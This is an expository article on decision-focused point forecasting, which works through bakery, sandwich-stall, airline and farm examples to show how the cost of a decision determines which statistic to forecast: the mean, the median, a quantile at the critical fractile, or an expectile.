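# Decision-focused point forecasts: choosing the forecast statistic by the cost of the decision it feeds

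## Forecasts, decisions and the cost of error

A point forecast is a single-number prediction of an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's bread sales, next quarter's economic growth or the drive time to an airport. Most people judge a forecast by how close it comes to the outcome. Decision-focused point forecasting judges it by the cost of the resulting decision, so the best number is the one that leads to the lowest-cost decision, even if another number would be closer to the outcome on average. The idea has developed in statistics, operations research and machine learning under several names, including decision-focused learning, task-based learning and operational statistics.

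Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts should be probability distributions, but finds single numbers in use almost everywhere, for reasons that range from reporting requirements to tradition. Electricity grid operators have a more practical reason to use them. Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Application-Driven Learning Applied to Reserves and Demand Prediction*, report that most operators still schedule power stations with models that treat the load forecast as certain. The usual alternative is to plan against a random sample of possible loads, but the schedule then changes with the sample, which makes the market less transparent and the schedule harder for participants to accept.

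### One number from a distribution

Suppose daily demand for a village baker's rye loaf is 8, 10 or 14 loaves, each with probability 0.3, or 24 loaves with probability 0.1, on days when a coach party stops. These figures form the baker's predictive distribution, the probabilities of all possible outcomes given what the baker knows when making the forecast. If the coach company phones the evening before to say that nobody is coming, the baker can rule out 24 loaves, and the other three outcomes become more likely.

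A statistic is a rule that turns a distribution into one number. A point forecast is always some statistic of a predictive distribution, even if the forecaster never wrote that distribution down. The mean multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results, which gives 12 loaves. The baker never sells exactly 12, but a mean need not be a possible outcome. The median is the middle of the distribution, here 10, because demand is 10 or less on at least half of all days and 10 or more on at least half. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. The 0.9-quantile for the rye loaf is 14, since demand exceeds 14 only on the one day in ten when coach parties come.

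A point forecast can also be another statistic, such as the mode, which is the most likely outcome. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, describes most firms' point forecasts this way. For the rye loaf, three outcomes tie for most likely. Several forecasters could agree on every probability in the baker's list and still report 10, 12 and 14 without any of them making a mistake.

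### Accuracy measures

People compare point forecasts by averaging some measure of error over many cases. The absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome. The squared error is that distance multiplied by itself, so one miss of 12 loaves counts as much as 36 misses of 2.

Absolute error and squared error favour different forecasts for the baker. A forecast of 12 misses by 4 loaves when demand is 8, by 2 when it is 10 or 14, and by 12 when the coach party comes, an average of 3.6 loaves. A forecast of 10 misses by 3.2 on average, and no other number does better. Under squared error, 12 does better than 10, averaging 21.6 against 25.6, because squaring gives more weight to the large misses on the rare days when the coach party comes. In general, the mean of a distribution, here 12, minimises expected squared error, and the median, here 10, minimises expected absolute error. A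 forecaster told only to "be accurate" therefore does not know which statistic to report.

Gneiting ran a simulation that shows how misleading scores can be when nobody settles beforehand which statistic to forecast. Three forecasters predicted the value of a volatile asset over 100,000 days. One knew the process generating the values and reported its true mean each day, while a pessimist always reported 0.05 and an optimist always reported 5. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist narrowly beat the informed forecaster on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist had the best relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast. The informed forecaster had the right distribution but reported the wrong statistic for these two measures. Reporting the median, which is a little under half the mean,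 lowers the absolute error to 0.86.

Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either the error measure or the statistic to forecast. Often they are told neither, and users have to guess which statistic a forecast represents. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, observe that users widely assume a point forecast to be a mean, often with little justification. They inferred the statistic that forecasts seemed to represent from published forecasts and outcomes, using the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth and rainfall forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In both cases the forecasts could be interpreted as quantiles (or as expectiles, an asymmetric relative of the mean) whose level shifted with circumstances, and both sets were overstated when an extreme event was expected.

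### From forecast to cost

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes how data leads to a decision and its cost. A model uses observable information, such as the weather or the day of the week, to produce a point forecast. The forecast replaces the unknown quantity in an optimisation problem, and the solution is called a plug-in decision, which is the decision that would be best if the forecast were certain to come true. The actual outcome then determines what the decision costs. For the baker, the optimisation is trivial. If 12 customers were certain to come, the best decision would be to bake 12 loaves.

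Suppose a spare loaf wastes £1 of flour and labour, while a lost sale forgoes £4 of profit. A baker who bakes 12 loaves loses £2 if 10 customers come and £8 if 14 come. Absolute error and squared error are the same on both days, because the baker is out by two loaves each time. The expected cost, which is each possible cost multiplied by its probability and then added up, takes the difference in losses into account. For 12 loaves it is 0.3 × £4 + 0.3 × £2 + 0.3 × £8 + 0.1 × £48, or £9 a day.

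| Loaves forecast and baked | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the median) | 25.6 | 3.2 | £11 |
| 12 (the mean) | 21.6 | 3.6 | £9 |
| 14 (the 0.9-quantile) | 25.6 | 4.0 | £7 |

Fourteen has the worst absolute error in the table and ties for the worst squared error, but no other number of loaves would cost the baker less. It is a quantile, and the critical fractile, a ratio of the two costs, determines which quantile the baker should use.

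The gap can be much wider than £2 or £4 a day. *Error measures*, a later chapter of the same textbook, considers slow-selling products with average daily demand of 0.6 units or less. The median daily demand for such a product is zero. A shop that picked its forecasting method by absolute error would forecast zero every day, and if it stocked what it forecast, it would never have the product on the shelf.

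Researchers often report the cost of a decision as regret, which is the cost of the decision taken minus the cost of the best decision in hindsight. A driver who spends 40 minutes on one road when another would have taken 30 has a regret of 10 minutes. For the baker, regret equals the cost of error, because with hindsight there would have been no spare loaves or lost sales. Regret is a severe standard because it compares the decision with one based on knowledge that nobody had at the time. Even the baker who bakes 14 loaves every day, and cannot do better, has an average regret of £7. The hindsight cost does not depend on the forecast, so, as Liu points out, one can drop it when fitting a model to fully observed outcomes, and two forecasting methods will rank the same way on average regret as on average cost.

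The baker knew the whole distribution and could still lose money by reporting the wrong statistic from it. In an example from Liu, the statistic is right but the model is wrong. A traveller chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost varies with an observable condition, such as the weather on a scale from 0 to 8. The traveller only needs to know whether the variable route's mean cost is above or below 1. The forecaster fits a straight line to a relationship that is not linear. The line with the best overall fit reaches a cost of 1 at a weather reading of 4, but the traveller should switch routes at a reading near 1, and so takes the wrong route for every reading in between. A second line fits the data much worse but reaches a cost of 1 at the right reading. Its errors far from that reading do no harm, even when they are large, because the traveller picks the same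 route anyway. Zero error guarantees zero regret, as Liu notes, but a forecast with large errors can also have zero regret.

Meteorologists drew a similar distinction decades earlier. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, separated a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what then happened, from its value, meaning the benefit decision makers get from using it. Murphy also listed consistency, the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, and a baker who announces "14" does less well on this criterion. *Choice under uncertainty* holds that a forecast expresses a belief about the future and is not a target, a plan or a decision. A firm may, without contradiction, forecast sales of 100,000 units, set its sales staff a target of 110,000 and order 120,000 from the factory. Keeping forecasts and decisions separate works well when whoever places the order can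 see the whole distribution, or at least a measure of its spread. It fails when the ordering software accepts one number and treats it as certain, because the only way to allow for unequal costs is then to adjust that number. Abolghasemi (2022), in *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation*, describes a long-standing debate among forecasters over whether to model forecasts and decisions separately or together.

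The choice of statistic would not matter if the future were certain. If the baker knew that exactly 12 customers would come, the mean, the median and every quantile would be 12, and so would the right number of loaves. Abolghasemi similarly notes that forecasting first and optimising afterwards gives optimal decisions when predictions are near-perfect and the optimisation model is correct, but that predictions are seldom that good. When demand is uncertain, the gap between the mean and the best quantile depends on the spread. In an example from *Choice under uncertainty*, a baker loses 10 cents on each unsold bagel and 1.40 dollars on each missed sale, and demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 80. The best number to bake is about 618. With a standard deviation of 20, it would be about 530. Baking the mean instead would cost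 the baker roughly 32 dollars more a day in the first case and roughly 8 dollars more in the second. The mean and the median are equal in both cases because a bell curve is symmetric. They differ only when the distribution is lopsided, as it is for the rye loaf with its occasional coach party.

### Three kinds of decision problem

A baker decides how many loaves to bake before opening and cannot adjust the number once the day's demand is known. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Staffing a shop for one shift and deciding how much spare time to build into a project schedule have much the same form.

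Many decisions can be corrected after the uncertainty is resolved, and such a correction is called recourse. *Forecasting Outside the Box* (2024) gives the example of a bike-sharing company that stocks its stations in the morning, before it knows where riders will turn up, and can later send a van to move bikes from full stations to empty ones. The best morning plan minimizes the cost of placing the bikes plus the expected cost of later corrections. Liu shows that the baker's problem also fits this pattern if selling counts as a second decision, in which the baker sells whichever is smaller, the stock or the demand.

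With recourse, the best decision depends on how the uncertain quantities vary together. For example, two bike stations might each need 10 bikes on half of all days and 20 on the other half. If one station is busy exactly when the other is quiet, 30 bikes are always enough, because the van can move them to where they are needed. If both are busy on the same days, 30 bikes leave ten riders without one on every busy day, however the van moves them. Any statistic computed for one station at a time, such as the mean, median or a quantile, is the same in both cases. A useful forecast for this company therefore has to be a pair of numbers chosen by considering both stations and the van together.

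When decisions are made over many periods, each one affects the next. A grocer who orders tinned tomatoes every Monday carries the unsold tins into the following week, so the right order this Monday depends on sales for several weeks ahead, and on what the grocer will have learned by next Monday and can still act on. The aim is to minimise the expected total cost of purchases, storage and lost sales over all the weeks. A complete treatment would have to consider every possible sequence of weekly sales, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of weeks. *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts* (2020) describes this difficulty for planning problems with many stages. The grocer can avoid it by forecasting a single sales figure for each week, ordering as though those figures were certain, and repeating the calculation each Monday with new forecasts,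 although any unsold tins ordered on the old forecasts remain in stock.

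## The newsvendor problem and the critical fractile

Suppose the owner of a stall at a railway station makes the day's sandwiches before the first train. The grocer can keep unsold tins until the following Monday, but the stall owner throws away unsold sandwiches at closing. Each sandwich costs £1 to make and sells for £7. Demand is 40, 60, 80, 100, 140 or 200 sandwiches, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Demand is high on days when the trains stop running and passengers have time to eat.

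Like the baker, the owner faces a newsvendor problem. Porteus notes in *The Newsvendor Problem* (2008) that such a problem also requires knowing the costs of having too much and too little. Each unsold sandwich costs the stall £1, the overage cost, and each sandwich it runs short costs £6 in lost profit, the underage cost.

### One more sandwich

Suppose the owner has made 80 sandwiches and is thinking about an 81st, which will sell if demand is 100 or more. Making it saves a £6 loss with probability 0.4, or £2.40 on average, and wastes £1 with probability 0.6, or 60p on average. It is worth making, and so is every one up to the 100th, because they all sell on the same days. The 101st sells only when demand is 140 or 200. It saves £1.20 on average and wastes 80p, so it is still worth making. The 141st sells one day in ten, which saves 60p on average and wastes 90p, so the owner should stop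 at 140.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of course notes, turns this argument into a rule. Write $c_u$ for the underage cost, $c_o$ for the overage cost and $F(q)$ for the probability that demand is at most $q$. Once the owner has made $q$ units, the next one sells with probability $1 - F(q)$. Its expected saving exceeds its expected waste as long as

$$c_u\,[1 - F(q)] > c_o\,F(q).$$

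Rearranging, the owner should keep adding units until, for the first time,

$$F(q) \ge \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

The ratio on the right is the critical fractile. For the stall it is 6/7, or about 0.857. Demand is at most 100 with probability 0.8, which is below the critical fractile, and at most 140 with probability 0.9, which is above it. The best order is therefore 140, the 6/7-quantile of demand.

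The same steps give the expected cost of every order. Making 100 sandwiches costs £104 a day in waste and lost profit. Each of the next 40 saves a net 40p, which reduces the cost to £88 at 140. Each one after that adds a net 30p, so the cost rises to £106 at 200.

Most of the practical work is getting the two costs right. MIT OpenCourseWare defines the overage cost as the purchase price minus the resale value of an unsold unit, and the underage cost as the selling price minus the purchase price. If the stall could sell its leftovers for 50p each, the overage cost would fall to 50p and the fractile would rise to 12/13, or about 0.92. The owner should then make 200 sandwiches.

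### The expected-cost integral

When demand can take any value in a range, it is easier to write down the whole expected cost and find its lowest point. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of demand, so that the area under $f$ up to $q$ equals $F(q)$. The expected cost of ordering $q$ is

$$C(q) = c_o \int_0^q (q - x)\,f(x)\,dx \;+\; c_u \int_q^\infty (x - q)\,f(x)\,dx.$$

The left-hand integral is the average number of units left over, and the right-hand one is the average number short. Raising $q$ slightly has two effects. It adds to the leftovers in every case where demand is below $q$, which has probability $F(q)$, and it reduces the shortage in every case where demand is above $q$, which has probability $1 - F(q)$. The limits of the integrals also move, but this changes nothing, because at $x = q$ there is neither a leftover nor a shortage. The slope of the cost is therefore

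$$C'(q) = c_o\,F(q) - c_u\,[1 - F(q)].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $F(q) = c_u/(c_u + c_o)$, the same fractile as before. The second derivative, $(c_u + c_o)\,f(q)$, is never negative, so the cost curve is convex and this $q$ minimizes it.

In *The Newsvendor Problem*, Janert derives the fractile from expected revenue as one minus the ratio of the purchase price to the selling price. For the stall, that is 1 − 1/7, or 6/7 again. The two versions agree whenever leftovers are worthless and a lost sale costs only its profit.

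### Lumpy demand and ties

The stall's demand takes one of six values, so the cost curve is made of straight pieces that meet at those values. No order has a probability of exactly 6/7 of covering demand, so the curve's lowest point is a corner, where the slope changes from negative to positive. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, state that in this case an order is optimal if the probability that demand is strictly below it is at most the fractile and the probability that demand is at or below it is at least the fractile. For 140 sandwiches, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, and 6/7 lies between them, so 140 is optimal.

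Several order quantities tie for the lowest expected cost when the fractile equals one of the cumulative probabilities. Suppose a lost sale cost the stall £4 instead of £6. The fractile would be 0.8, exactly the probability that demand is at most 100. Each sandwich from the 101st to the 140th would save 80p and waste 80p on average, so any order from 100 to 140 would cost an average of £76 a day. The MIT OpenCourseWare rule, which picks the smallest quantity whose cumulative probability reaches the fractile, would select 100. An owner who dislikes bad days might prefer 140, because the most expensive day would cost £240 instead of £400.

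### From bank reserves to naval stores

The newsvendor problem was studied before it had that name. Francis Ysidro Edgeworth presented *The mathematical theory of banking* to the British Association in September 1886 and published it in 1888. A bank needs enough cash to pay its depositors, but any excess sits idle. According to Rossi's *Inventory Analytics* (2021), Edgeworth used the central limit theorem to decide how much cash to hold. Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random amounts roughly follows a bell curve, so a bank with many depositors can estimate how likely total withdrawals are to exceed a given reserve. *125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ* credits Edgeworth with the first publication on the newsvendor problem.

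The modern version of the newsvendor problem came out of military logistics. In the summer of 1950, the US Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to RAND, the US Air Force's think tank, to work on inventory control (Klein 2007, *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*). With the mathematician Theodore Harris, they wrote *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak 1951), which is mainly about stock that carries over from one period to the next. It first solves a single-period model that contains the newsvendor problem as a special case.

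Their model has more costs than the stall's. An organisation pays $b_0$ for each unit, less a discount for large orders that depends on a constant $b_1$, and pays $c$ to store it. It gains $a$ from each unit delivered. If it runs out, it suffers a fixed penalty $A$ plus a further penalty $B$ for each unit short. On how large such penalties can be, they quote Richard III, who offered a kingdom for a horse. The best stock $S$ satisfies

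$$c + b_0 - 2b_1 S = A\,f(S) + (B + a)\,[1 - F(S)].$$

The left side is the cost of buying and storing one more unit, and the right side is its expected benefit. Without the discount and the fixed penalty, the equation reduces to $1 - F(S) = (c + b_0)/(B + a)$. For the stall, a sandwich costs £1 and brings in £7, so the probability of running out should be 1/7, and the best stock is the 6/7 quantile of demand. The fixed penalty $A$ makes the best stock depend on the density at $S$ as well as on the probability of running out, so the costs alone no longer determine which quantile to stock.

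The newsboy problem, later renamed the newsvendor problem, also dates from 1951, when Morse and Kimball used it as an example in a book. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (Pury, 2025) lists two 1952 papers by Dvoretzky and colleagues, one for a known demand distribution and one for an unknown one.

### Accuracy against cost

The stall's forecaster could report the median, the mean or the 6/7-quantile, and the owner could make that many sandwiches. The pinball loss in the table measures error by penalising forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates, set here to match the stall's costs.

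| Forecast and order | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Expected cost per day | Expected pinball loss at level 6/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (the median) | 30 | 2,120 | £140 | 20.0 |
| 94 (the mean) | 32.8 | 1,924 | £114.80 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 34 | 1,960 | £104 | 14.9 |
| 140 (the 6/7-quantile) | 58 | 4,040 | £88 | 12.6 |

The forecast of 140 leads to the lowest cost of the four but is the least accurate on both usual measures. Its mean absolute error is nearly twice the median's, and its mean squared error is more than twice the mean's. A manager who chose forecasters by either measure would reject the one who reported 140 and pay at least £26.80 more a day. Even a forecast of 200, with a mean absolute error of 106, would lead to a cost of £106 a day, which is less than the cost of using the mean.

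The pinball loss, also called the quantile loss, ranks the forecasts in the same order as cost. For a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, a forecast $q$ and an outcome $x$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(x, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(x - q) & \text{if } x \ge q, \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - x) & \text{if } x < q. \end{cases}$$

The pinball loss at level 0.5 is half the absolute error. At level 6/7, each unit of demand above the forecast counts six times as much as each unit below it. Multiplying the loss by $c_u + c_o$, which is £7 for the stall, gives £6 for each sandwich short and £1 for each left over. The newsvendor cost is therefore the pinball loss at the critical fractile, multiplied by the sum of the two costs. Kumar and Mouchtaki set that sum to 1, so that the cost equals the loss. This loses no generality because it only changes the unit of money.

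This equivalence lets us score forecasters without running a stall. Their average pinball loss over past forecasts and outcomes shows how they would have ranked on cost. Minimising that average over past data, called quantile regression, estimates the quantile. Costs with a different shape need other loss functions and often other statistics.

### Wrong costs and missing demand

Owners seldom know their costs exactly. Suppose the stall's accountant spreads the rent over the sandwiches and reports that each one costs £1.75 to make. The rent is the same whatever the owner orders, so it should not enter the calculation. Including it makes a lost sale appear to cost £5.25 and a leftover £1.75, a ratio of 3 to 1, which lowers the fractile to 0.75 and the order to 100. The real costs have not changed, so the smaller order raises the daily cost of lost sales and leftovers from £88 to £104.

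Smaller mistakes in the ratio may cost nothing. The best order is 140 for any ratio between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so an owner who believed 5 to 1 or 8 to 1 would still order the right amount. With smooth demand every mistake costs something, but small ones cost little because the cost curve is nearly flat around its minimum. If demand followed a bell curve, believing 5 to 1 when the truth is 6 to 1 would raise the expected cost by about half a per cent, and believing 3 to 1 would raise it by about 9 per cent.

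In experiments, people who know the costs and the demand distribution still tend to order too close to average demand, which researchers call the pull-to-centre effect. At the stall, an owner who ordered exactly the average would lose £26.80 a day.

Sales records can also mislead an owner about the distribution of demand. Suppose a stall makes 100 sandwiches a day and sells out on 40 per cent of days. On those days its till shows 100 sales whether 100, 140 or 200 people wanted one. If the owner treats sales as demand, the 6/7-quantile is 100, so the current order looks right even though it is too small. More days of the same records will not help, but a few days of ample stock will. Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated how much, using the Kaplan–Meier method for survival data with missing endings and measuring regret against the best order for the true distribution. With 50 past observations, replacing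 one with a day of ample stock reduced the worst-case regret by about 23.5 per cent, and replacing five reduced it by about 61 per cent.

### Service targets as implied costs

Many firms do not estimate an underage cost at all. They set a service level, such as a 95 per cent chance of not running out, and stock accordingly. Arrow and colleagues point out that earlier writers on inventories had worked this way, and that any such target contains an implicit judgement about the damage a shortage does. If the target is the probability level $\tau$, the critical fractile formula, read backwards, gives the ratio of costs that would justify it:

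$$\frac{c_u}{c_o} = \frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}.$$

A target of 90 per cent implies that a unit short costs 9 times as much as a unit left over. At 95 per cent the ratio is 19, and at 99 per cent it is 99. The ratio rises steeply near 100 per cent, where a manager may regard one more percentage point as a modest improvement. Arrow and colleagues give a similar calculation for bell-curve demand. Stocking two standard deviations above average demand leaves a 2.3 per cent chance of running out and, if there is no fixed penalty, is right only if delivering a unit is worth 44 times what it costs to buy and store. At three standard deviations the multiple is 740.

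They recommend using the calculation to check judgement. The penalty for running out is hard to estimate outside a commercial firm, so it helps to guess a penalty, work out the probability it implies and ask whether that probability seems reasonable. The stall's owner could also work backwards from a target to the penalty it implies. Making 200 sandwiches every day to meet a 95 per cent target is right only if a lost sale costs £9 or more, perhaps because disappointed customers never come back. If a lost sale costs £6, the target wastes £18 a day.

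A second mistake can come from reading "service level" as the share of demand met, which *125 years of inventory management* calls the fill rate. The critical fractile is the probability of meeting all of the day's demand. Making 140 sandwiches meets all demand on 90 per cent of days but 93.6 per cent of demand overall, since most customers get a sandwich even on a day when the stall runs out. An owner who wants to serve 95 per cent of customers needs 153 sandwiches, while one who wants no shortage on 95 per cent of days needs 200. MIT OpenCourseWare, however, uses "fill rate" for the probability of meeting all demand. *125 years of inventory management* prefers that probability as a measure, partly because it is easier to observe. A shop can see whether it ran out, but it seldom knows how many people left without buying.

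### Airline seats

Airlines face the newsvendor problem when they divide a fixed number of seats between fares. Ken Littlewood of the British Overseas Airways Corporation published a rule in 1972 for a flight with two fares, where the passengers who want the low fare book first. The airline has to decide how many seats to hold back for high-fare passengers before it knows how many there will be.

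Suppose a flight has 300 seats, a low fare of £50 and a high fare of £350, and demand for high-fare seats has the same six values and probabilities as demand for sandwiches. If the airline holds back one seat too many for high-fare passengers, the seat flies empty when it could have earned £50, so the overage cost is £50. If it holds back one too few, it sells a seat for £50 that someone would have bought for £350, so the underage cost is £300. The ratio is again 6 to 1, so the airline should hold back 140 seats and sell at most 160 at the low fare.

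Littlewood's rule gives the same answer by comparing a certain fare with an uncertain one. The airline accepts a low-fare booking as long as the low fare is at least the high fare multiplied by the probability that a high-fare passenger will want that seat. A 140th protected seat would sell at the high fare with probability 0.2, for an expected £70, which is more than the £50 low fare. A 141st would earn an expected £35, so the airline is better off selling it at the low fare. In general, the airline protects seats up to the quantile of high-fare demand at level one minus the low fare divided by the high fare, which is Janert's formula with the low fare in place of the purchase price.

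### Planning as though the quantile were certain

As with the baker's loaves, the plug-in decision for the stall is always to order the forecast amount, since ordering too much or too little costs money and a perfect match costs nothing. Choosing a forecast therefore amounts to choosing an order, so the best forecast is the order with the lowest expected cost, which is the quantile of demand at the critical fractile.

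Ordering software with no information about costs or uncertainty can thus place the optimal order if someone gives it 140, because the choice of quantile already accounts for the costs. However, the software will project sales of 140 and no waste, when on average the stall sells 88 sandwiches and throws away 52. Everyone also needs to know which statistic the number is. An owner who took 140 for the average and added the usual safety margin of 46 would make 186 sandwiches and pay £101.80 a day.

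Planning on the quantile works this simply because nothing else limits the order. MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example of a newsstand that sells three journals, each with normally distributed demand. Each copy short costs 3 dollars and each copy left over costs 50 cents, the same 6 to 1 ratio as at the stall. The best orders are 123, 82 and 36 copies, or 241 in total, but the newsstand has room for only 200. If its owner treats the three quantiles as certain demand, the projected shortage of 41 copies costs the same however it is split among the journals, so the plan gives no basis for choosing which orders to cut.

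The right solution lowers the probability of meeting demand equally for all three journals, from 86 per cent to about 72 per cent, with orders of roughly 104, 68 and 29. If the forecaster had issued the 0.72-quantiles, the owner would have ordered those quantities. But that level depends on the size of the newsstand and the demand for all three journals, so the forecaster could not have worked it out from the two costs alone.

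## From a cost function to the statistic to forecast

The station stall loses £6 for every sandwich it is short, but many costs don't rise in proportion to the shortage. A caterer who runs a little short can buy rolls next door, while one who runs badly short may lose a contract. The best statistic to forecast usually changes with the shape of the cost function.

Write $L(x, y)$ for the loss when the forecast is $x$ and the outcome turns out to be $y$. The forecaster does not know $y$ but has a predictive distribution for it, and so can work out the average loss for every candidate $x$. The best point forecast is the candidate with the lowest average:

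$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; E\,[L(x, Y)],$$

where $Y$ is the uncertain outcome and $E$ averages over the predictive distribution. Statisticians call $\hat{x}$ the Bayes rule for the loss. With a smooth loss, as Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, explains, one finds it from the slope. At the best forecast, the slope of the loss with respect to $x$ must average zero, because otherwise a slightly higher or lower forecast would do better.

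### Squared, absolute and lopsided losses

The slope of the squared error $(x - Y)^2$ is $2(x - Y)$, which averages zero when $x$ is the mean. For the stall that is 94 sandwiches. The slope of the absolute error is $+1$ when the forecast is too high and $-1$ when it is too low, so it averages zero when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side. That gives the median, 80. If a unit short costs more than a unit left over, the balance tips, and the newsvendor argument leads to the quantile at the critical fractile, which is 140. (With lumpy demand the average slope may never be exactly zero, and the best forecast is the point where it changes sign.)

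Now suppose that the cost grows with the square of the miss, and that a shortage costs six times as much as a surplus of the same size. Setting the average slope to zero gives

$$6\,E\,[(Y - x)^+] = E\,[(x - Y)^+],$$

where $(z)^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The solution is the 6/7-expectile, 132 sandwiches for the stall. At that number the average shortage is 7.6 sandwiches and the average surplus is 45.6, exactly six times as many. The 0.5-expectile is the mean.

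A quantile depends on how often demand exceeds it, and an expectile also depends on how far. If the stall's busiest days brought 400 customers instead of 200, the 6/7-quantile would still be 140, but the 6/7-expectile would rise from 132 to 209.

The Huber loss is squared for small misses and linear for large ones. If the switch comes at a miss of 30 sandwiches, the best forecast for the stall is 84, between the median and the mean. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) connects this statistic to investments with a fixed up-front cost and a cap on both profits and losses.

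### Exponential loss

Errors in one direction can be disastrous and errors in the other merely expensive. Lee's examples include a dam, where underestimating the peak water level is much more serious than overestimating it. The economist Hal Varian proposed the linear-exponential or LINEX loss in 1975. With the error defined as $e = y - x$, outcome minus forecast, it is

$$L = \exp(a e) - a e - 1.$$

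If $a$ is positive, the loss grows exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. A negative $a$ reverses this, and so does defining the error as forecast minus outcome, so anyone who borrows a value of $a$ should check the sign convention first. Setting the average slope to zero gives $E[\exp(a(Y - x))] = 1$, or

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{a} \ln E\,[\exp(a Y)].$$

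For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best forecast is $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$, which shifts the mean in proportion to the variance. The stall's demand does not follow a bell curve, but the general formula still applies. It gives a best forecast of 105 sandwiches with $a = 0.01$ and 86 with $a = -0.01$. At $a = 0.01$, a shortage of 10 costs about 7 per cent more than a surplus of 10, while a shortage of 100 costs nearly twice as much as a surplus of 100.

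### Percentage errors

Businesses like percentage errors, which let them compare products that sell in very different volumes. Gneiting collected three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used the absolute percentage error, which is the size of the miss divided by the outcome. Dividing by the outcome gives more weight to misses when the outcome is small. The forecast with the lowest expected error is therefore the median of an altered distribution, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the outcome and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

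Minimising percentage error can push a forecast far below both the mean and the median. Suppose a shop sells 1 umbrella on 40 per cent of days and 10 on the rest. The median is 10 and the mean is 6.4, but the forecast with the lowest average percentage error is 1. It misses by 90 per cent on the busy days, which averages 54 per cent over all days. A forecast of 10 is right on the busy days but misses by 900 per cent on the others, which averages 360 per cent. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100 per cent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. In Gneiting's simulation of asset values, some of which were close to zero, the best strategy under this measure was to forecast almost zero. A forecast of one ten-billionth had an average error of 100 per cent, compared with about 26 million per cent for the true mean.

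At the stall, the best forecast under absolute percentage error happens to be 80, the same as the median, because demand is lumpy. Squaring the percentage error lowers it to 66. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome favours high forecasts, which is why the optimist in Gneiting's simulation won on relative error.

| Loss | Best forecast | For the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 94 |
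| Absolute error | Median | 80 |
| Linear, with shortages six times as costly | 6/7-quantile | 140 |
| Squared, with shortages six times as costly | 6/7-expectile | 132 |
| Squared up to a miss of 30, linear beyond | Huber statistic | 84 |
| LINEX with $a = 0.01$ | Shifted mean | 105 |
| Absolute percentage error | Median, with probabilities divided by the outcome | 80 |
| Squared percentage error | Mean, with probabilities divided by the outcome squared | 66 |

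A forecaster cannot minimise two of these losses at once unless the same forecast is best for both. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five accuracy measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting points out that no one could design a procedure to do best on both, and suggests that the Bureau's leaders name the statistic they want.

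### The loss that a decision creates

A decision maker does not need to pick a loss from a list, because the decision already implies one. Write $C(w, y)$ for the cost of decision $w$ when the outcome is $y$, and $w(x)$ for the plug-in decision based on forecast $x$. Then

$$L(x, y) = C(w(x),\, y) - C(w(y),\, y).$$

This is the regret from acting on $x$. It is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is right. Clements (2005), in *Decision-based Evaluation*, likewise judges a forecast by the expected loss from the actions people base on it.

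A farmer decides how much wheat to grow before knowing the price. Growing $w$ tonnes costs £$w^2/2$, because each extra tonne needs poorer land. At a price of £$y$ a tonne, the profit is $yw - w^2/2$, which is highest when $w = y$. A farmer who forecasts a price of £180 therefore grows 180 tonnes. If the price turns out to be £200, the profit is £19,800, but 200 tonnes would have earned £20,000. The £200 difference is half the squared error, and the same holds for every forecast and every price, so squared error is the right loss for this farmer.

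Few decisions have a squared-error loss. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, derived the conditions a decision maker's preferences must meet for squared error to be the right measure, and found them highly restrictive and not very realistic. They reject the common defence that any smooth loss is approximately squared near its minimum, and propose losses in which the loss from an error can depend on the level at which it occurs. The farmer's loss changes shape once the farm runs out of land. If the farm can grow at most 150 tonnes, forecasts of £180 and £300 lead to the same crop, so confusing them costs nothing.

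### When the mean is enough

Even with too little land, the farmer can still rely on the mean price, because the profit is linear in the price. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making*, prove that this holds for any such problem. Suppose there are several uncertain quantities $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the cost of decision $w$ is

$$C(w, y) = a(w) + y_1 b_1(w) + \dots + y_n b_n(w),$$

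where $a$ and the $b_i$ can be any functions of the decision. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$E\,[C(w, Y)] = a(w) + E[Y_1]\, b_1(w) + \dots + E[Y_n]\, b_n(w) = C(w,\, E[Y]).$$

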